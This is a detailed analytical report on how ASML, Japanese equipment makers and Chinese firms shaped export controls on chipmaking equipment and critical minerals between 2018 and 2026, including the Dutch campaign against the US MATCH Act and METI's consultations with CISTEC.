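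The American companies had a stronger case on market share. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) examined sales by the three American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron, and found that the non-American companies had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened controls on the American ones. Currently restricted firms supplied 45 percent of the combined China revenue of four of the five companies between 2022 and 2024. These findings support the American companies' complaint about their competitors, but they also show that all five were still selling to companies that Washington considered dangerous. Members of Congress could use the same findings to argue for tighter controls on everyone.

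### Chinese substitution

The companies also predicted that controls would push China to replace foreign products with its own. In 2023 BIS conceded that its rules might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers. It said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and could not make. This approach is a version of the foreign availability test, and it works only while China cannot make those items.

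Chinese equipment makers have advanced furthest in machines for etching and for depositing thin layers of material. The market research firm TrendForce reported that after the December 2024 rule, Piotech, which makes deposition machines, said its products covered every generation of technology on China's domestic production lines. Piotech had a commercial reason to sound confident, and its machines may still be slower or less reliable than American ones. AMEC, the etcher maker from the 2015 foreign availability case, still imported about 20 to 40 percent of its components.

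AMEC's history also complicates the companies' argument. AMEC kept growing after BIS lifted its controls on selling American etching machines to China, and the Chinese government kept subsidizing the industry. Controls probably made Chinese chipmakers more willing to try domestic machines, but substitution had continued even when they could buy American ones freely.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. That policy would reduce American sales even if Washington lifted its controls, though Chinese officials might not have adopted it without the controls.

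The government's case for controls looks strongest where China has no good substitute. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions a year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips. Controls on EUV machines and advanced chips seem to have delayed China by several years, while controls on etching and deposition equipment have delayed it much less.

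## ASML and the Dutch government, 2018 to 2026

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Its business there is selling and maintaining DUV machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. ASML sold 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025. Chinese chipmakers most want immersion DUV machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. By printing several patterns in turn on one layer, a factory can use these machines to make chips that would otherwise need EUV. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that SMIC had used ASML's immersion machines to make an advanced processor for Huawei.

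### What China is worth to ASML

Chinese customers accounted for between 12 and 17 percent of ASML's total net sales from 2018 to 2022, according to the company's annual reports. Their share was 36.1 percent in 2024 and 29.1 percent in 2025 (ASML, 2025).

| Year | China's share of ASML's total net sales | Sales to China (billions of euros, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 12% | 1.4 |
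| 2020 | 17% | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 26% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 36% | 10.2 |
| 2025 | 29% | 9.5 |

Most of the jump came within a few months. China's share was 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 percent in the third, according to Caixin Global (2026). ASML said it was filling orders from 2022 and earlier, when it could not make enough machines to meet demand. Chinese buyers also had a reason to take delivery quickly, because the Dutch government had announced new controls in March 2023.

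China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*. According to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range*, ASML expects a share of about 20 percent for the whole year, and the low end of its 2026 sales forecast allows for new export restrictions.

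### The EUV license

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch license to send one to China. In 2018 SMIC ordered one and the Dutch government granted a license. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had then campaigned to stop the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte when he visited in July 2019. Soon afterwards the Dutch government let the license lapse.

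The sequence is good evidence of American influence, though the account relies on unnamed officials. It is much less informative about ASML's influence. Officials could withhold a license without a new rule, so they published no draft that outsiders could compare with what the company wanted. ASML said only that it was waiting for a decision.

### The controls of 2023

After the American rule of October 2022, Washington wanted the Dutch to restrict immersion machines as well. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that November that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. In December ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told the newspaper NRC that the company had already sacrificed enough, since it had lost its EUV sales in China while American equipment makers earned a larger share of their revenue there. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's sales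 in 2022, compared with around 30 percent of the revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA before the American rule.

In January 2023 Dutch, Japanese and American officials reached an understanding in Washington that none of the three governments published. On March 8 Schreinemacher wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would introduce a national control. Her letter gave security reasons, including keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, and did not name China or ASML.

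On the same day, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that the control would apply only to the "most advanced" immersion machines. ASML had not received an exact definition, but it took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and its successors. It expected no material effect on its results and said that less advanced machines served makers of older types of chips well.

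The regulation followed ASML's reading. Schreinemacher published it in June 2023, and it took effect on September 1. It required a license to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less. Overlay measures how precisely a machine places one printed layer on top of another. The rule covered the NXT:2000i but not two slightly less precise models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

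This match is weaker evidence of influence than comparing texts can provide, because ASML had published an interpretation rather than a request, and it may have learned from talks with officials roughly where the limit would fall. The Netherlands also had no equivalent of the quarterly reports that American lobbyists must file, so the public cannot see what the company asked for in private. It is clear only that officials chose a limit that ASML had already told its investors it could accept.

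ASML's public arguments were about how China would respond to export controls. Wennink warned governments in January 2023 that Chinese companies would eventually build the machines themselves if they could not buy them. This does not conflict with his reassurance to investors, which concerned the next few years. Only the reassurance can be checked so far, and it was correct, as ASML's sales to China more than doubled in 2023.

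### Two older machines, two governments

In October 2023, a few weeks after the Dutch limit took effect, BIS went further and extended its own controls to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when they were going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. American rules normally apply to a foreign-made product bound for China only if American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. BIS set the threshold at zero for these machines, so a single American component was enough. It exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

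That exception allowed the Dutch government to regain control over licensing. In September 2024 Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, added the two models to the Dutch list, citing growing security risks. From then on ASML applied for export licenses to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial results.

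On paper the Dutch rule was broader than the American one. It required a license for every destination outside the European Union, whatever kind of chips the buyer made. A company that cared only about the amount of paperwork would have preferred the American version. ASML had several reasons to prefer a Dutch license anyway:

- The Dutch minister responsible for foreign trade has to answer to a parliament that cares about the country's largest company. American officials have no such duty to ASML.
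- ASML can object to a Dutch refusal and go to court, while the American export control law exempts most licensing decisions from the usual review.
- KLA competes with ASML in measuring and inspection equipment. An application to BIS gives details of ASML's Chinese customers to a government that also hears from KLA.
- American policy toward China can change quickly during trade talks, and ASML warns investors that it does not control the licensing process or the approval criteria.

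The advantage has limits, because Washington can also pressure the Dutch licensing office. ASML had Dutch licenses to ship the newer immersion machines until the end of 2023. On January 1, 2024, it disclosed that the government had partly revoked a license covering the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for some of those shipments to stop. The revocation affected a small number of customers, but it shows that ASML's Dutch licenses depended on the government's willingness to refuse American requests.

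In January 2025, Klever announced further license requirements, covering some measuring and inspection equipment from that April. ASML again expected no significant effect.

### Servicing machines already in China

A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that ASML sold years ago. When the US rule of October 2022 restricted such work by Americans, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch and Chinese engineers could continue.

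Washington also wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, Lim reported in 2024. In August of that year, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some servicing licenses expire at the end of the year. Prime Minister Dick Schoof answered that his government would weigh ASML's economic interests against other risks. The Netherlands did not impose a general ban, preferring to judge licenses case by case. In May 2026, IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) described continuing American pressure over maintenance.

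Money alone does not explain why feelings about servicing in China are so strong. ASML does not report what it earns from that work, but its published figures allow an estimate. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2025, according to TrendForce, or about €8.1 billion out of €24.5 billion. ASML's total sales to China were about €9.5 billion, which leaves roughly €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades, or about 4 percent of the company's revenue.

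The Chinese factories have much more at stake, because they could lose output from machines that would cost billions to replace and that no other company can match in quality. This is the strongest argument for a ban, but also a reason to expect China to retaliate against Dutch companies. A ban would also have drawbacks for the governments that want it. ASML's engineers see how customers use its machines, and customers who lose the engineers' help will train their own staff or hire other firms, which ASML already lists as a business risk.

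### The threat to leave

ASML's best-documented success with the Dutch government concerned its growth in the Netherlands rather than export controls. After the November 2023 election, parliament was moving to cut a tax break for skilled migrants and limit the number of foreign students. Wennink said in January 2024 that if ASML could not bring in the workers it needed, it would grow elsewhere. In March the press reported that the cabinet was working on a secret plan, code-named Beethoven, to keep the company in the country.

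On March 28, 2024, the cabinet announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, technical education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven. In return, it said, it expected ASML to keep its legal, tax and actual headquarters in the Netherlands. The next month the company and the city signed a letter of intent for a new site with room for 20,000 workers.

ASML's public complaints were about migration, housing and power supply, not export controls. The government responded within months and named the company when it explained why. Moving would have done little to free ASML from export controls, because it would still have used American components and run factories in Connecticut and California, and a move to France would have replaced one EU licensing office with another. The government's response to the threat to move shows how much Dutch ministers wanted to keep ASML. That probably made them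 more willing to defend it in Washington, but nobody has documented a bargain that tied ASML's staying to that defence.

### How much the Netherlands conceded

Every Dutch restriction on lithography machines since 2019 followed an American request or rule, which suggests that the Netherlands yielded to the United States. Whether it won narrower controls than the United States wanted depends on which machines ASML could still sell.

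| From | New restriction | Lithography machines ASML could still ship to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government withholds the EUV license | All DUV machines |
| September 2023 | Dutch license for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i and all "dry" DUV machines, which have no water film; newer immersion machines until the end of 2023 under existing licenses |
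| November 2023 | American license for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if they are going to advanced factories | Those two models to other factories; dry machines |
| September 2024 | Dutch license for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, whatever the factory | Those two models with a Dutch license; dry machines |
| April 2025 | Dutch license for some measuring and inspection equipment | As before |

Washington got nearly every machine it asked for onto a control list, but it took years. Between 2023 and 2025 ASML sold about €27 billion worth of goods and services to China, more than three times as much as in the three years before. Much of this would have been legal even under stricter rules, since many buyers make older types of chips. Still, Chinese chipmakers had ample time to stock up on immersion machines, and the two models that the Dutch left uncontrolled in 2023 can print advanced chips if a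 factory accepts lower output. The narrower control therefore benefited ASML but was considerably less effective at its stated purpose.

The Dutch government resisted American pressure more successfully on licensing than on which equipment to control. It kept case-by-case decisions, refused a general servicing ban, and got an exemption from the American rules of December 2024. Dutch officials also had their own security concerns. In 2023 the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and ASML had suffered thefts of technical information. The Netherlands might therefore have adopted some controls even if Washington had not asked, though probably not on the same schedule.

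### The campaign against the MATCH Act

The arrangement came under threat in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, after which Washington would apply its own. It would cover all of ASML's immersion machines and forbid the company to service those already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That is plausible as a worst case because it is roughly a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 sales, which is nearly everything the company sells in China.

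The new trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington on June 23 and met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. "It's exceptional that I'm coming here to broadly outline our concerns to Congress," he told Bloomberg. He said the Netherlands also wanted to keep sensitive technology from harming its security, but that cooperation had to be voluntary. It was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated afterwards, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

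That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The government hoped membership would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

By mid-November the US bill to curb ASML's exports was gaining support. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this partly to reports, unrelated to ASML, linking Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The Dutch foreign ministry called rules that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". On November 26 trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might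 be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

The government then looked for allies. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected on November 30 that allies should agree on export controls, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). In Paris on December 2, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Beside him, President Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament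 sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Ministers talk mostly about sovereignty, an argument that holds whether or not the controls work, while ASML talks about what China will do. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that restrictions would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. The same month, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

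The two statements are consistent if Chinese chipmakers neglect domestic machines because they can still buy ASML's. A ban on immersion machines would then give them a reason to turn to domestic ones. But China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. If its companies have still made little progress, an export control can cause a long delay, and a supporter of the bill could quote Fouquet in its favor.

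According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), Jetten also maintains that existing agreements are enough, and his cabinet says Dutch export controls are among the strictest in Europe. That argument will not persuade many members of Congress, who compare Dutch rules with American ones. The same article put the chance of stopping the bill at close to zero as long as it remained attached to the annual defense legislation, which Congress was due to vote on in mid-December.

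Investors seem to agree the risk is serious. Darroch reported that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in early December. On December 7 Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington. He was now asking for changes to the bill rather than for Congress to drop it.

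## Japanese equipment makers and their ministry, 2019 to 2026

Japanese equipment makers deal mainly with METI, through committees, letters and phone calls. Their influence is harder to see than ASML's, because ASML and Dutch ministers argue much of their case in public. METI started Japan's first big chip dispute of the period, and the suppliers followed its orders.

### South Korea, 2019

On July 1, 2019, METI announced that exporters would need a separate license for each sale of three materials to South Korea, starting three days later. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits) and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Until then suppliers had used bulk licenses, which cover many shipments. In August the cabinet also took South Korea off Japan's list of most trusted destinations.

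METI said that South Korea's export controls were inadequate and that trust between the two governments had broken down. Seoul saw the measure as retaliation for 2018 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced laborers. Nobody has documented a Japanese company asking for the measure, and the suppliers had good reason to dislike it, since Samsung and SK Hynix were among their largest customers. METI received more than 40,000 comments on removing South Korea from the trusted list and said about 95 percent were in favor. With so many comments, most must have come from the general public.

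The suppliers applied for licenses, and METI granted the first in August. Photoresist exports held steady, but hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea collapsed as Korean chipmakers switched to domestic producers. METI lifted the restrictions on the three materials on March 23, 2023, after the South Korean government announced its own plan to compensate the laborers.

### The 23 types of equipment

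Eight days later METI proposed controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Washington had lobbied Tokyo for months to join its restrictions on China, and the American, Dutch and Japanese governments had reached their unpublished understanding that January. The breakdown below comes from *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a nonprofit that advises exporters and speaks for them. CISTEC was founded in 1989 after the Toshiba Machine scandal.

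| Type of equipment | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down very thin films of tungsten, cobalt or ruthenium |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; machines that coat wafers for EUV printing; pellicles (protective covers for EUV masks) |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut deep, narrow holes |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that use heat to close gaps in metal wiring |
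| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

The Taipei Times reported that about 10 Japanese companies would need export licenses. Tokyo Electron, the largest, makes deposition, etching and coating machines. Screen makes cleaning equipment, Lasertec makes equipment for testing EUV masks, and Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion lithography.

For lithography machines, METI used a formula that estimates the finest line a machine can print. The exporter multiplies the light's wavelength in nanometers by 0.25 and divides by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. A machine with a result of 45 or less needs a license. For an immersion machine with 193-nanometer light and an aperture of 1.35, the result is about 36. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine with the same light cannot have a result below 48. Canon sells only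 dry machines of this general kind, so they stayed outside the entry. The Wassenaar list uses the same formula with 0.35 instead of 0.25, which gives the immersion machine a result of 50, so METI brought it under control by changing that one number.

The rule applies to every destination and does not mention China. The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan was not following the United States, that the controls were not a ban, and that companies had told the ministry to expect a limited effect. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023) explains that exporters can use broad bulk licenses for trusted destinations, but for China they need an individual license or a narrower bulk license for one established customer. The trusted group has 42 members, including Taiwan and, despite the 2019 dispute, South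 Korea.

An unnamed ministry official later told Reuters that "all you need to do is control the item", according to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site. Not naming China probably also made retaliation less likely. Japanese exporters doubted that the controls were as neutral as their wording. CISTEC told METI that the controls were obviously aimed at countries using advanced weapons to challenge the international order, and asked it to explain the threat more concretely.

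### What the consultation changed

BIS had issued its October 2022 rule without asking for comments first. Before adopting its own rule, METI took comments for a month on both the ordinance that lists the equipment and the circular that defines its terms, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan to Strengthen Its Export Control Regulations* (2023).

CISTEC's general comment, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (2023), was mostly favorable. CISTEC preferred a list of named machines to the American approach of restricting almost anything that goes to an advanced factory. Its second comment, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), went through the entries one by one and proposed new wording. The table compares some of these requests with METI's May 2023 circular, *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023), and with its 2024 revision, explained in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正*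 (2024).

| Equipment | CISTEC's request, April 2023 | METI's text, May 2023 | METI's text from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet cleaning with "surface modification" | Define the term and leave out ordinary removal of contaminants | Covers only silylation | Unchanged |
| EUV mask inspection | Cover only checks for particles and defects | Covers only checks for defects, including particles | Unchanged |
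| EUV pellicles | Define "pellicle" | A film joined to its frame that protects a mask from particles | Unchanged |
| Dry cleaning with several chambers | Cover only equipment for cleaning or removing surface contaminants | Exempts resist removal and some inert-gas methods | Covers only cleaning and removal equipment |
| Immersion lithography | Add a limit based on overlay | No such limit | Overlay of 2.4 nanometers or less |
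| Carbon film deposition | Change "stress" to "compressive stress" | "Stress" | "Stress" |

The first row matters most commercially. Screen is a leading maker of machines that wash wafers one at a time. CISTEC warned that "surface modification" could mean washing with any liquid other than water, which would have put most of these machines under export control. METI limited the term to silylation, a treatment that makes the surface repel water so that tall, thin structures do not collapse as the wafer dries. Only factories making very fine chips need this treatment. The ministry kept the entry on its list, but its definition probably exempted most of the machines that the wording might have covered.

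CISTEC asked METI to add these definitions, so they were presumably not in the draft, and their appearance a month later is good evidence of influence. The 2024 changes are harder to attribute to lobbying. The wording on dry cleaning is very close to CISTEC's, but METI said it was taking account of other countries' controls and ensuring fair competition. CISTEC itself found in *「貨物等省令」の一部改正案等に対する意見募集について（速報）改訂版* (2024) that the revisions to seven entries closed gaps with American rules. BIS had used the same 2.4-nanometer limit in October 2023, so METI would probably have adopted it anyway.

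METI conceded less to foreign critics. Two Chinese business groups told the ministry that the draft was too broad and unclear, according to China Daily. METI kept all 23 entries and the July start date, which CISTEC had not asked to delay.

### Committees, letters and an email address

CISTEC's public requests are only part of how companies reach the ministry. In June 2023, CISTEC's subcommittee on chip equipment and materials wrote to two METI section heads by name, with copies to four of their staff. The letter, *貨物等省令第６条第二十二号、第二十三号の改正要望* (2023), proposed exact wording to stop exporters from classifying one chip material under two entries. An American company would more likely send such a request through a lawyer or a formal comment.

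Advisory councils handle larger questions. In April 2024, a subcommittee of METI's Industrial Structure Council recommended that Japan work with allies on controls when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could not agree. METI proposed new controls that followed this advice two days after publishing the report. The report also led to a rule that companies must tell METI about certain planned transfers of technology abroad and discuss them with the ministry. METI assured commenters that it did not aim to stop such transfers, according to CISTEC's *「技術管理強化のための官民対話スキーム」に関する改正貿易外省令、告示の公布について* (2024).

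Much of the contact consists of individual exporters asking METI questions. In a 2025 consultation on unlisted goods that might end up in weapons, someone asked how to classify a part if the seller knew only that it would go into chipmaking equipment. METI replied that it could not give one rule for every case and gave an email address (CISTEC (2025)).

Japanese industry has been bolder in criticizing foreign rules. In 2020 nine associations jointly asked for restraint in American and Chinese laws that apply abroad. In its 2023 comment CISTEC complained that Japanese firms had to pay American lawyers to find out whether a foreign direct product rule covered their machines, even when it did not. CISTEC asked METI to get Japan exempted, as Washington had done for its Russia sanctions. BIS did exempt Japan in December 2024, though Washington had its own reasons to bargain with Tokyo.

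CISTEC also asked for a Japanese blacklist of dangerous foreign buyers, which looks like a tighter control. A company that refuses a Chinese customer because of an American list risks trouble under Chinese law, and a Japanese list would let it point to its own government's decision. METI's 2025 revision included a new list of foreign users linked to conventional weapons, but it is unclear how much the companies' request contributed.

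Outsiders cannot see what companies told METI before it published the draft in March 2023, though Nishimura confirmed that the ministry had been talking to them. METI replied to the 2025 comments without identifying who sent each one, and Japan has no equivalent of American lobbying reports. CISTEC has asked METI to judge case by case when companies want to repair machines already in China, sell equipment that also makes older chips, or supply Japanese-owned factories there. METI's rules allow this for all three, but the ministry does not publish its decisions on individual licenses, so only it and the applicants know how often it approves them.

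### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

METI extended the list in September 2024 to quantum computers, chips that work near absolute zero, technology for the newest type of transistor, and scanning electron microscopes that can copy a chip's design. The microscope entry has seven technical conditions and exempts machines that load wafers from standard factory containers. The fictional Orrin would be exempt if it loads wafers that way. Further additions took effect in May 2025. A correction to a circular METI issued that November defines total processing performance in the same way as the American rule (METI's *令和７年１１月１４日付け公布「「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について」の（別紙１）の修正内容*).

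American officials wanted Japan to do more than add items to its control list. In 2024 they pressed it to restrict repairs to machines that Chinese factories already owned. Domino Theory said they might also want limits on photoresists, and reported that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had written to Japan's ambassador to ask for tighter controls.

*China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. According to its unnamed sources, Toyota privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals essential for making cars. Toyota's views carried extra weight because it had invested in a new chip factory in Kumamoto run by TSMC, the Taiwanese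 chipmaker. A Toyota spokesperson said only that the company constantly reviews how it buys materials. Tokyo Electron declined to comment.

If the report is right, Toyota, a carmaker, was one of the most influential companies in the dispute. It had nothing to gain from selling etching machines to China and a lot to lose if China retaliated. Toyota could cite a precedent from 2010, when a territorial dispute led China to suspend exports to Japan of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. But the reported warning was about a risk, and it does not show that Toyota asked METI to refuse the American requests.

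Japan went ahead with its September additions a few days after the report appeared. According to Domino Theory, the additions drew almost no press coverage and no significant public reaction from China, although they closely resembled new American controls. Japan's later additions may be part of what it offered in return for the December 2024 exemption. Both sets of additions applied to all destinations, which let METI move closer to American policy without announcing a measure against China.

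### Older equipment and sales to China

Nishimura's prediction of a limited effect was correct at first. Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose sharply after the rule took effect.

| Period | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 43% |
| April–June 2024 | about 50% |
| Second half of 2024 | 40% |
| January–March 2025 | 34% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the company's head of investor relations, quoted in *Japan's chipmaking companies can't quit the China chip market* (Lim, 2023). The figures for the second half of 2024 and early 2025 come from *Tokyo Electron Reportedly Sees China Sales Dropping to 30% in 2025* (TrendForce, 2025).

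Tokyo Electron gained from the same early buying and demand for older equipment as its American competitors. Many of the new Chinese factories made chips of 28 nanometers and larger, which go into cars and household appliances. The head of Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition machines, said small factories were "springing up like mushrooms" across China. He expected China to provide almost half of his company's revenue, up from a historical 30 percent. A study by Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, cited by Domino Theory, found that Japan's own restrictions generally did not reduce its exports, while American rules applied to Japanese goods did. This fits with CISTEC devoting so much of its comment to the American rules. Japan's restrictions may have had little effect because METI licenses generously, or because its list covers products China was buying in small numbers anyway.

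Combined sales to China by Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai fell 10 percent in the financial year to March 2026, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper blamed Japan's controls, while Nikkei Asia, which compiled the figures, attributed the fall to Beijing's promotion of its own equipment makers. The two explanations overlap, since the controls gave Beijing another reason to promote domestic makers. Under either explanation, METI could not reverse the fall simply by issuing more licenses.

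The MATCH Act could cost Japanese companies more than METI's rules have, but Japan has responded much less visibly than the Dutch government. In July, TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) described Japanese suppliers as reassessing their exposure to China. Tokyo Electron earned 34 percent of its revenue in China in early 2025, compared with ASML's 27 percent, so it has as much reason to object. Because Japan's control list already resembles the American one, the bill would probably hurt Japanese companies most by restricting repairs and spare parts, which METI can still allow case by case.

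## Chinese companies and China's own export controls, 2020 to 2026

China has no lobbying register. Japanese exporters publish many of their requests to METI through CISTEC, but Chinese industry associations rarely publish anything comparable. Outsiders can see what the Chinese government announced, when, and which companies gained or lost, but rarely what any company asked for.

### Two sets of rules

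China restricts exports under two laws. The Export Control Law covers dual-use items, and MOFCOM publishes a yearly catalogue of those that need a license (MOFCOM, *2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》*, 2025). The Foreign Trade Law covers technology, meaning designs, patents and know-how. Under it, MOFCOM and the science ministry keep a second catalogue that bans some technology exports and requires licenses for others. They have revised it several times since 2001.

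Under the 2024 dual-use regulations, MOFCOM can consult companies and associations when it changes the control list, and it sometimes publishes drafts for comment. Associations also pass the government's messages to companies, and under the Export Control Law they are expected to advise their members and promote "self-discipline". State-owned enterprises have the closest contact with officials because the government appoints their senior managers. China Rare Earth Group, which Beijing created in 2021 by merging several state companies' rare earth businesses, can reach officials without hiring a lobbyist, but its managers are unlikely to oppose a policy in public.

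### The algorithm entry and TikTok

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Later that month the two ministries added an entry to the technology catalogue, covering technology that recommends content to individual users by analyzing their data. A sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm now needed a Chinese license. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade law scholar, said through the state news agency that ByteDance should consider whether to stop its negotiations. ByteDance applied for a license in September, but its deal with Oracle and Walmart stalled, and in 2021 a federal appeals court put ByteDance's challenge to Trump's order on hold.

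Nobody has shown that ByteDance asked for the export control entry that covers its algorithm, and the timing suggests that Beijing itself wanted to control the sale of TikTok's American business. After Congress passed a law in 2024 that required a sale, ByteDance argued in an American court that it could not comply, partly because China would not let it sell the algorithm. The courts upheld the law anyway. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which it kept 19.9 percent. It licenses the algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data. The control helped ByteDance keep ownership of its most valuable technology, but it also gave Beijing a veto over what the company could sell.

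### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium and refines most of the world's rare earths. MOFCOM's main controls on these minerals, and a later control on drones, each followed a foreign measure that Beijing opposed.

| Chinese control | Foreign measure shortly before |
|---|---|
| July 3, 2023: licenses for gallium and germanium | June 30: the Netherlands publishes its control on immersion lithography machines |
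| December 3, 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2: BIS releases its chip equipment and memory rule |
| April 4, 2025: licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | April 2: President Trump announces new tariffs |
| October 9, 2025: more rare earths, and foreign goods made with Chinese ones | September 29: BIS extends its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed firms |
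| August 5, 2026: tighter controls on drone-related items for the United States | American bans on Chinese equipment and on imports from 43 more Chinese companies |

The last row comes from CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), which calls the Chinese measures retaliation. In October 2025 MOFCOM cited both the American rule of September 29 and the risk that buyers would divert Chinese materials as reasons, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes the same sequence. The dates fit retaliation much better than lobbying by producers, and no mining company is on record asking for any of these controls.

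Exporters lost sales at first. China exported no gallium or germanium products in August 2023, the first month of licensing. After the April 2025 rule, exports of rare earth magnets fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about three-quarters below the previous May. The seller had to send officials a statement from the foreign buyer about how it would use the magnets, and MOFCOM had 45 working days to decide. In June, European car parts makers said officials had approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications. Foreign buyers also complained about being asked for commercial secrets on the forms. Magnet exports recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August, so the magnet makers lost a few months of business to the delays but kept their market.

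Some producers may have gained from higher prices. A kilogram of dysprosium, one of the seven rare earths, sold for about $850 in Europe in May 2025, roughly three times its price in early April. Prices inside China rose much less, so an exporter with a license could earn the difference. Northern Rare Earth, one of the two large state groups, reported a profit of 931 million yuan for the first half of 2025, up from about 45 million a year earlier. But it mainly produces light rare earths, which the April rule did not list. A general recovery in rare earth prices and the government's limits on mining probably explain more of its profit than the export controls do.

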